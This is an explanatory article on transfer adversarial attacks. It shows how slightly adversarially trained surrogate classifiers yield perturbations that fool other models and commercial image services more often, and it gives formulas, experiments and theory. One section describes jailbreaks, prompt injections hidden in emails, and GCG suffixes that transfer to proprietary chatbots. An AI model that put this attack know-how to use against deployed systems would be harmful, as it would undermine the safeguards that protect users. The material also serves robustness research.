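# Attacking hardened surrogate models to find stronger attacks on deployed systems

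## How an attack built on one model is used against another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a change to each that was too faint for a person to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture shown in the paper an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable to a person still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed changes about a sixteenth as strong left none. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that plain linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks.

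These examples also transfer between models, which makes them a security problem for systems whose internals attackers cannot see. Szegedy and colleagues altered digit images until one small network got all of them wrong, then fed the same images to a second, smaller network. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, but made no errors on images with somewhat stronger random noise. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, with the first network misclassifying only 6.6% of the images altered to fool the second. Examples transferred even between networks that had no training images in common.

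### The steps of a transfer attack

A transfer attack is built on one model and applied unchanged to another. The attacker first chooses a surrogate, a model whose weights they have and can run at will. The target is the model they want to fool, whose weights they can't access. Many papers use "source" to mean surrogate, but it is useful to reserve it for the model on which an attack first succeeded, whether or not anyone chose that model as a surrogate. With language models, for example, people often find a prompt that works on one system and only later try it on others.

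The perturbation budget is the largest change the attack may make to an input. For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 16/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes 16/255 as the common setting for transfer tests and treats 4/255 as deliberately strict.

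Within that budget the attacker searches for the most damaging change, and the standard search is projected gradient descent. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the surrogate with weights $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse, and the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}$ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so each value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$, however steep its slope. The set $B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)$ contains all images within the budget $\varepsilon$ of the original, and $\Pi$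 clips values outside the budget back to its edge. A typical run has ten steps of 1.6/255, just enough for a pixel value that always moves in the same direction to reach a budget of 16/255.

The attacker then submits the finished image to the target. In the strict version that Awad and colleagues study, the attacker sends the target no queries while building the attack.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, so the attacker replaces the correct label in the search with the chosen label $t$ and moves the image towards it. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) write the untargeted condition as $G(x+\delta)\neq y$ and the targeted one as $G(x+\delta)=t$, where $G$ is the target model and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The targeted condition is much harder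 to meet. Their simplest targeted attack, with a standard ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, succeeded 9.6% of the time against the convolutional network VGG-16 and 0.8% of the time against ViT, which uses the transformer design.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal on the model under test. For untargeted attacks Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define it as

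$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x^{adv}_i\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{adv}_i)\neq y_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of altered images, $f$ is now the target, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Papers differ in what they let into the count. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* admits only inputs that every surrogate and target handled correctly beforehand. Springer and colleagues keep images that the target already got wrong and plot that baseline next to their results, and Awad and colleagues report the accuracy the target has left. Figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, even at the same budget.

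Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, images made with the plain iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 99.6% of the time, but fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and ViT 7.5% of the time. They call this overfitting because the search exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. Most research on transfer aims to close this gap.

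### Attacks with more access to the target

An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the target's weights and gradients, can run the same search directly on the target without a surrogate. According to the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, people study this case mainly to learn how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. Attacks that query the target need less access than white-box attacks but more than transfer attacks. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate gradients from how the scores change. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

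Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that keeping the weights secret blocks white-box attacks and that limiting the rate of queries makes query-based attacks less effective. They consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat because the attacker interacts with the target only once, when delivering the attack. Unlike an attacker who can query the target and adjust to its responses, one who relies on transfer has to choose a surrogate beforehand and learns whether it was a good choice only when the attack succeeds or fails. The categories overlap in practice, since some attackers use queries to train a surrogate that imitates the target.

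### Hardening a model

Hardening is any training or added component meant to make a model resist attack. It can be a filter that detects altered inputs or a step that cleans them, but the form that matters most for image models is adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its objective as a min-max problem, a form that later work has kept. It has two parts:

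$$R_\theta(x,y)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every}\ i}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

$$\text{choose}\ \theta\ \text{to minimise}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[R_\theta(x,y)]$$

The first line gives $R_\theta$, the worst-case loss on a single image $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The maximum is over all changes $\delta$ that alter no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value number $i$. This is the same problem the attacker solves, and training solves it approximately with the same projected gradient descent. In the second line, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that average.

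The budget $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the surrogate is hardened. Mild hardening means training against very small alterations, while heavy hardening uses alterations of the size found in robustness benchmarks. Springer and colleagues measure the training budget by the overall length of the change across all pixels ($\ell_2$), so their 0.1 is not on the same scale as a budget of 4/255 per pixel value.

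Heavy hardening makes a model more robust, but only partly, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The standard version classified 95.2% of clean images correctly and 3.5% under a 20-step white-box attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained version classified 87.3% and 45.8% correctly. Nearly a decade later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to such small perturbations as largely unsolved, and they regard it as a toy problem.

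### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models face two counterparts of the adversarial example, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in data the model will read, such as an email it is about to summarise, to make it act against its user's wishes. Both kinds of attack can transfer from one model to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites GCG as the prominent example. This 2023 method uses models with public weights to search for a string of text, and strings found that way also worked on proprietary systems, including ChatGPT and Claude.

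Finding such a string is much harder than finding adversarial changes to pixels. A pixel value can move by 1.6/255 and the result is still an image. Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies between one token and the next. The gradient can suggest which token swaps might help, but the attacker has to test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 trial prompts each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a 20-token suffix, whereas the image attack above took ten steps.

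In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two automated text attacks that could change up to 30 tokens. The better attack made GPT-2, a model with no safety training, emit toxic text in up to 84% of cases, but it never exceeded 8% against Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid such text. The low rate on Vicuna reflected the weakness of the attacks at least as much as the strength of the model, because the attacks also failed on test cases built so that a successful input was guaranteed to exist. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work on the wording directly, including reinforcement learning, guided search and human testing.

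Rando and colleagues argue that attacks are also harder to define for text than for images. A limit on changes makes sense for an image because the altered picture should still look like the original, but a jailbreak can be any text of any length, so it has no natural limit. There is also no exact loss for "harmful", so researchers optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request, and then usually use another language model to judge the outcome. Attack success rates are less reliable for language models than for classifiers, partly because many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

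Gupta and colleagues argue that an attack can transfer only if it changes the input rather than the model's internal representation of it. Let one network compute $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the input into internal numbers and $w$ weights them. A second network stores the same information in other coordinates, with $\tilde\phi=Q^{-1}\phi$ and $\tilde w=Q^{T}w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two give identical outputs on every input, so an altered input does the same damage to both. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first network's output shifts by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$, and in general these have little to do with each other. Their experiments broadly support this. Prefixes optimised as raw internal vectors, with no corresponding words, jailbroke the language model they came from and mostly did nothing to others.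 Text suffixes optimised on two models that accept both images and text had success rates from 0% to 100% on other models of that type.

### Three things called a harder surrogate

"Attack a harder surrogate" can mean hardening a given model, choosing a source model that is already hard to attack, or making the attack search more demanding.

Springer and colleagues compare attacks built on versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, trained to different degrees of robustness. This comes closest to isolating the effect of hardening. Awad and colleagues have the same aim and use standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. However, they downloaded the standard versions and trained the others themselves, so the two versions of an architecture may differ in more than hardening.

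An attacker can choose a surrogate that is already hard to attack from among finished models. Fenaux and colleagues rank published defended classifiers by their robustness to a strong white-box attack, then use the least robust, the median and the most robust as surrogates. These models come from different research groups and can also differ in architecture and training method. With language models, an attacker could similarly collect prompts that beat the most resistant system available and try them on other systems. If those prompts transfer well, the reason may be that only unusually strong prompts beat the resistant system, which would be true even if hardening had no effect on the model's gradients.

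Adding constraints to the search leaves the surrogate's weights alone. A method called RAP, one of those Wang and colleagues test, looks for an altered image that still fools the surrogate after a second, opposing change $n$ of limited size has done its best to undo the damage:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{adv}+n),y\big)$$

On the same standard, unhardened ResNet-50, this raised success on VGG-16 to 87.8%, from 36.5% for the plain attack and 57.9% for a version with momentum. Improving the search also helps when the surrogate is already hardened. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) changed only the search on mildly hardened ResNet surrogates and raised targeted success on the transformer Swin from 13.1% to 25.7% with the smaller surrogate and from 23.2% to 41.6% with the larger.

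Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support another, and the results already differ. Springer and colleagues find that the degree of hardening greatly affects transfer within a single architecture, while Fenaux and colleagues find that the surrogate's robustness matters little across ready-made defended models.

### Why a hardened surrogate might be expected to fail

Hardening the surrogate makes the attacker's job more difficult, because the surrogate has been trained to resist exactly the kind of search the attacker runs. The search will fail more often or find weaker attacks. An attack that works poorly on the surrogate, whose internals the attacker can see, seems unlikely to work on a model the attacker can't inspect. The transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues fit that expectation. Their standard wide network had 79.7% accuracy against examples built on a heavily hardened network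 of the same architecture, but 0.0% against examples built on another standard network.

But Springer and colleagues found that attacks built on a slightly hardened surrogate transfer better than those built on a standard one. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) calls this pattern "intriguing". Awad and colleagues also report an advantage for adversarially trained surrogates and describe their result as "contrary to intuitive expectations".

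## Mildly hardened image classifiers make better surrogates

Before 2021, most work on stronger transfer attacks tried to improve the search by adding momentum, varying the image between steps or changing the loss. In a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year, Springer and colleagues kept the best search they knew of and changed the surrogate instead. They had tried the idea on a small scale in an earlier paper, but the 2021 paper was the first thorough test, and later work on mildly hardened surrogates builds on it.

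### The 2021 experiment

The surrogates were ten versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was a standard model (level 0). The other nine had gone through adversarial training at levels 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Levels measure the overall length of a change, so comparing them with the attack's budget takes a conversion. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that moves every value by 16/255 makes a change of length

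$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 24.3$$

A surrogate at level 0.1 has therefore trained only against changes about 240 times shorter than the longest the attack can make. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by about a fifteenth of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Even at level 5, each value moves by only about 3.3 steps.

Springer and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, one from each class, and assigned each a random wrong class as its target, using every class once. With so many classes, an attack would rarely succeed by luck. The search ran for 300 steps per image. At every step it randomly resized, cropped and sometimes flipped the image before computing the gradient, then blurred the gradient slightly and carried over part of the previous step's direction. These additions make the search less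 likely to fit the details of one surrogate.

The choice of loss also matters. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss for the assigned wrong class $t$ is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the surrogate gives that class. Its slope with respect to the logit $z_t$ is $-(1-p_t)$, which shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident in $t$, so the search stalls. The logit loss, $-z_t$, has a constant slope of $-1$, so the search continues. On the standard surrogate, switching to the logit loss alone raised success against VGG-16 from 9.6% to 40.0%.

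The targets were eight convolutional networks and four transformers. CLIP, one of the transformers, was not explicitly trained on ImageNet's labels. It learned to match pictures with short descriptions, and classifies a picture by finding the class name whose encoding is most similar to the picture's. The table shows the targeted success rates (%) that Springer and colleagues report for four of the twelve targets, with the logit loss and a budget of 16/255.

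| Target model | Design | Level 0 (standard) | Level 0.1 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | convolutional | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ViT | transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | transformer | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The level 0.1 surrogate beat the standard one on all ten targets that have exact figures. The gain was smallest on the convolutional network DenseNet-121, from 77.9% to 84.0%, where there was little room to improve. It was largest on ResNet50V2, from 15.3% to 64.5%. ResNet50V2's architecture is very similar to the surrogate's, but that was evidently not enough to make an attack transfer.

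Hardening the surrogate also helped more than switching to the logit loss. With plain cross-entropy, the level 0.1 surrogate outperformed the standard surrogate with the logit loss on all ten targets, though only narrowly on DenseNet-121 (78.8% against 77.9%). Springer and colleagues then scored the same altered images as untargeted attacks, and mild hardening again raised the success rate on every convolutional target.

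### Why success rises and then falls

Success against the convolutional targets peaked at about level 0.1 and then dropped. At level 1, attacks built on the hardened surrogate still did better than those built on the standard one against most of these targets, but they did worse against DenseNet-121 and NASNetLarge. They weakened further at higher levels. The result is compatible with the older finding by Mądry and colleagues that attacks built on a heavily hardened network transfer badly to standard ones. The benchmark-grade hardened models used as surrogates in large studies are also heavily hardened.

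Springer and colleagues offer a hypothesis that explains the curve through features, the patterns a network measures in an image. A standard network uses both robust features, which small changes to the image barely affect, and fragile ones, which small changes easily alter. An attack on a standard surrogate can succeed by changing a few very fragile features that other networks may not use. A mildly hardened surrogate relies less on these, so the attack has to change features that many networks share. A heavily hardened surrogate also does not use some features that standard targets still depend on, so the attack leaves them unchanged and has less effect on the target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* instead explains the curve by a trade-off between how smooth the surrogate's loss is and how closely its gradients match the target's.

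A picture in *Everywhere Attack* fits the feature account. It shows the result of an attack that starts from a plain grey image and pushes a mildly hardened ResNet-50 towards the class "chickadee". The resulting pattern contains one large, recognisable bird.

The best level was higher for the transformer targets. Between levels 0.1 and 1, success rose slightly on ViT and more than doubled on CLIP, while it fell on all eight convolutional networks. Standard surrogates had almost completely failed against transformers, and Springer and colleagues infer that transformers and standard convolutional networks rely on largely different features. If so, an attack on a transformer loses little when the surrogate drops fragile features specific to convolutional networks, and gains when the surrogate concentrates on the sturdier features that both designs use. That would raise the best level, though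 the experiment did not test this directly. An attacker who does not know the target's design would have to settle for a level in between.

The best level also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, level 1 did better than level 0.1 on eight of the ten targets, including six of the convolutional ones. An attacker therefore can't assume that 0.1, which was best for one combination of loss and search, will be best for others.

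Springer and colleagues attacked five hardened convolutional networks, all trained at level 3. Attacks built on the standard surrogate did not transfer to them, even though a 16/255 budget allows changes up to eight times as long as those the targets had trained against. The attacks succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate's level increased. The feature account predicts this, because a hardened target no longer relies on the fragile features that an attack on a standard surrogate exploits.

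### Whether internal features transfer

If shared features explain the curve, a good attack should change many of the target's features in the intended way as well as its final label. An attack that works through a few very vulnerable features could change the label and leave most of the others unchanged. Springer and colleagues ran a second experiment to distinguish these possibilities. It used the representation, the list of numbers in a network's second-to-last layer, from which the network computes its answer.

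They chose ten photographs as goals and 990 others as starting points, all from different classes. For every pair they searched for a change that would bring the surrogate's representation of the starting photograph as close as possible to its representation of the goal:

$$\delta=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}{\arg\min}\ \big\|F^{\text{rep}}(x)-F^{\text{rep}}(y_0+\delta)\big\|_2$$

Here $x$ is the goal, $y_0$ is the starting photograph and $F^{\text{rep}}$ gives the surrogate's representation. This procedure produced 9,900 altered images for each surrogate. They ran each altered image and its goal through the target model and computed the cosine similarity of the two representations. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the averages for the same four targets.

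| Target model | Level 0 | Level 0.1 | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Feature transfer followed nearly the same curve as label transfer. It peaked at level 0.1 for seven of the eight convolutional targets and between 0.25 and 1 for the four transformers. By level 5, it had fallen below its level 0 value for most convolutional targets but was still above it for all four transformers. Attacks on the standard surrogate moved few of the targets' features in the intended direction, even where they had often produced the intended label. DenseNet-121, the easiest target in the first experiment, was a partial exception, with a similarity of 0.672. Springer and colleagues conclude that a mildly hardened network shares many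 features with every standard network they tested, although standard networks do not necessarily share many with each other.

These similarities can be compared between surrogates but not between targets. With the standard surrogate, CLIP's similarity is higher than VGG-16's, yet the label attack worked on CLIP only 0.4% of the time. CLIP probably gives fairly similar representations to any two photographs. The match between the two curves is also only a correlation across ten surrogates. Part of the decline at high levels of hardening could have a simpler cause. A heavily hardened surrogate's features are difficult to change, so the search may end further from its goal on the surrogate itself.

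### Repeats with newly trained surrogates

The ImageNet evidence from 2021 is limited to one architecture, ResNet-50, and one checkpoint per hardening level. Training many hardened ImageNet models was too expensive, so Springer and colleagues used checkpoints that Salman and colleagues had released in 2020. With only one checkpoint per level, we can't tell how much of the difference between neighbouring levels comes from chance in a single training run. Springer and colleagues also did not attack several hardened surrogates at once, though they expected that to work even better.

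They trained their own surrogates to repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern with smaller effects. Feature similarity peaked at level 0.03 or 0.05 for all ten targets, including ViT and CLIP, so the higher best level for transformers did not reappear. The peak is closer to the ImageNet one than it looks, because ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixel values, and a change of the same length therefore moves each CIFAR-10 value seven times as far. Levels 0.03 and 0.05 correspond to about 0.2 and 0.35 on ImageNet.

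*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* avoids relying on single checkpoints by training three surrogates at each of seven levels of hardening for each dataset. The surrogates are ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 models on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Attack success again rose at low levels of hardening and fell at high ones, and the best level varied with the dataset and the attack's budget.

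The gains on ImageNette were large even with plain projected gradient descent, which lacks the additions in the 2021 search. At 16/255, mild hardening raised targeted success from 33.6% to 84.7% on VGG-16 and from 19.5% to 88.3% on MobileNetV2. Results varied between training runs by only a few percentage points. Mild hardening lowered accuracy on clean test images only slightly, from 96.7% to 96.0% on ImageNette and from 94.4% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10.

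With a budget of 4/255, the advantage was much smaller and sometimes disappeared. On ImageNette, targeted success against VGG-16 was 2.1% with either surrogate. On CIFAR-10, mild hardening raised untargeted success against VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3% but lowered it against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%.

The curve also appears in tests on commercial image-recognition services, whose models the attacker doesn't know. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports the results of sending the altered ImageNette images to three of these services. The table shows untargeted success rates (%) at 16/255.

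| Service | Standard surrogate | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

Level 1 was best on all three, and level 5 lost most or all of the gain. This contradicts *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), in which Mao, Fu and colleagues tested commercial services and found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer. Any study that pools mild and heavy hardening could miss the effect, because mild hardening can raise attack success while heavy hardening can lower it.

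### Hardened surrogates with a better search

By 2025, mildly hardened surrogates were familiar enough that *Everywhere Attack* described them as an accepted, efficient way to build targeted attacks that transfer. It uses ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 surrogates at level 0.01, the lowest that Springer and colleagues had tried, and contributes a new way to search for the attack. Networks differ in which part of an image they rely on to recognise a given class, so an attack that plants signs of the assigned class in one region may miss the region the target model relies on. The method divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random at every step. It copies each chosen block onto its own blank background, then looks for a change that pushes all nine partial images and the full image towards the assigned class.

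*Everywhere Attack* also reports results for a standard ResNet-50 on the same targets, so we can see how hardening and the better search combine. The table gives average targeted success (%) at 16/255 over Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Swin. CFM, the strongest of the six attacks in the comparison, mixes in features from other images as interference during the search.

| Attack | Standard surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
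|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 38.6 | 46.0 |
| Logit loss with blocks | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| CFM | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| CFM with blocks | 69.8 | 71.2 |

The hardened surrogate has the higher average in every row, but its lead shrinks from 7.4 points with the plain logit loss to 1.4 points with the strongest combination. Adding the blocks reduced the benefit of hardening for all six attacks. The two improvements probably overlap, since both make an attack depend less on the quirks of one surrogate. An attacker who already has a very good search may therefore gain little on average from hardening the surrogate this mildly.

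Against VGG-16, unlike on average, the hardened surrogate did worse than the standard one with five of the six attacks before the blocks were in use. With the logit loss, success fell from 61.9% to 55.9%, whereas Springer and colleagues had seen it nearly double at level 0.1. The difference in level may be part of the reason. The comparison model may be another, because the standard ResNet-50 in *Everywhere Attack* was already a much better surrogate for VGG-16 than the one in the 2021 experiment (61.9% success, compared with 40.0%).

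*Everywhere Attack* also tests attacks made with its hardened ResNet-50 on Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returns a list of labels. An attack succeeded if the list included the assigned class or one close in meaning. On 100 images, CFM succeeded 26% of the time without the blocks and 47% with them. The increase is evidence for the better search, but the test included no standard surrogate, so it doesn't show how much hardening contributed.

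## Why mild hardening helps and heavy hardening hurts

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes the rise and fall in transfer success to two effects of adversarial training. The training makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps attacks transfer, but it also turns the surrogate's gradients away from those of other models, which hinders transfer. As hardening increases, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while the gradients keep drifting apart.

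### Smoothness and gradient similarity

The gradient at an image gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. On a smooth surrogate, that direction changes little as the attack moves away from the original image. On a rough one it swings around, and the search can end on a peak in the loss that other models don't have. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures smoothness by the curvature of the loss:

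$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell_F(x,y)$ is the loss of surrogate $F$ on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. A lower average $\sigma_F$ over the data $\mathcal{D}$ means a smoother surrogate.

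Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and that of the target $G$ at the same image:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity between two models' gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 0.141. This is small but well above what chance would produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

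The theory comes from *TRS* (2021), which, as a defense, trains several networks as one combined classifier and tries to stop an attack on one from working on the others. Smoothness and similarity have to be considered together because two networks can draw nearly the same boundary between classes and still have gradients at right angles almost everywhere, if the boundaries are jagged enough. Dissimilar gradients therefore don't prevent transfer on their own, but they do limit it between smooth networks. So smoothing a surrogate helps an attacker only while its gradients still roughly agree with the target's.

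### A lower bound on transfer

*TRS* proves a lower bound on the probability that an untargeted attack transfers, meaning that both models classify the clean image correctly and both get the altered one wrong. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* adapts it to the curvature measure above. For a change $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

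where

$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y')-\ell_F(x,y)-\overline{\sigma}_F\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2}$$

$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\overline{\sigma}_G\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

The attack fools the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the two models' error rates on clean images. $\overline{\sigma}$ is the highest curvature over the data, and $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine.

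Both $c_F$ and $c_G$ are distances along a gradient. To fool the surrogate, the attack has to raise the loss on the correct label until some wrong label has a lower one. Movement along the gradient provides part of this increase, and curvature can provide the rest, up to $\overline{\sigma}_F\varepsilon^2/2$. Subtracting that contribution leaves $c_F$, the least distance a successful attack must have moved along the surrogate's gradient. If the surrogate is smooth, curvature can contribute little, so $c_F$ is large. For the target, $c_G$ is the distance along its gradient that is enough to fool it even if curvature reduces the attack's effect.

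The proof connects the two distances through the angle between the gradients. An attack that moves $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient also moves at least $c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$ along the target's. The square root is the distance between unit vectors along the two gradients, which is 0 if they point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. A standard inequality then converts this minimum movement along the target's gradient into a limit on how often the attack falls short of $c_G$.

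Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes errors on clean images. The bound then simplifies to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ \frac{c_F-c_G-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}}{\varepsilon-c_G}$$

The numerator is the movement that success on the surrogate guarantees, minus the movement the target requires, minus what the attack may lose because the gradients disagree.

The table gives an example with made-up numbers. The budget $\varepsilon$ is 1, $c_G$ is 0.1, and $c_F$ is 0.95 minus half the surrogate's curvature.

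| Surrogate | Curvature | $c_F$ | Lowest cosine | Lost to disagreement | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.80 | 0.550 | 0.980 | 0.20 | 28% |
| Mildly hardened | 0.20 | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Moderately hardened | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Heavily hardened | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.820 | 0.60 | 25% |

Mild hardening removes most of the curvature, which adds 0.30 to $c_F$, and reduces agreement by only 0.10. Heavier hardening has almost no curvature left to remove, so the bound falls with the cosine.

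The cosines in this example are unrealistically high because realistic ones would not give a positive bound. A change of length $\varepsilon$ cannot move further than $\varepsilon$ along any gradient, so $c_F$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If the target requires any movement, the bound can therefore be above zero only when the lowest cosine exceeds 0.5. The measured average between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 was 0.141, so the theorem does not guarantee any transfer between networks like these. It is still a useful guide to which properties should matter and in which direction, but only experiments can show that they do.

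### How adversarial training smooths a surrogate

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* splits the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises into the loss on the clean image and the extra loss the attack adds. If the clean image sits at a local minimum of the loss, its gradient there is zero, and the extra loss depends mainly on the curvature:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y)\ \approx\ \ell(x,y)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2$$

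In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the training budget. Minimising the left side also penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget.

This assumption is strong because training images rarely sit exactly at a minimum, and at a true minimum the gradient would have no direction to compare with another model's. When the gradient isn't zero, the extra loss under a very small budget is roughly $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$, so mild hardening mostly shortens the gradient. The claim that it also reduces curvature therefore depends on measurements, which support it. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, curvature fell steeply at the lowest training budgets and then flattened, with little variation between training runs. Gradient similarity fell gradually over the whole range of budgets.

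The same paper tested how well the two properties predict attack success across surrogates. Together they accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation, depending on the target and the attack's budget. Adding the surrogate's clean accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate raised this by at most five percentage points. Similarity was usually the stronger predictor.

On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more as the attack's budget grew. Against VGG-16, the correlation between smoothness and attack success rose from 0.61 at 4/255 to 0.77 at 16/255, while the correlation between similarity and success fell from 0.92 to 0.82. This makes sense because a small change stays close to the original image, where the gradient changes direction little even on a rough surrogate. It also helps explain why mild hardening helped so little at 4/255.

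### Why the gradients drift apart

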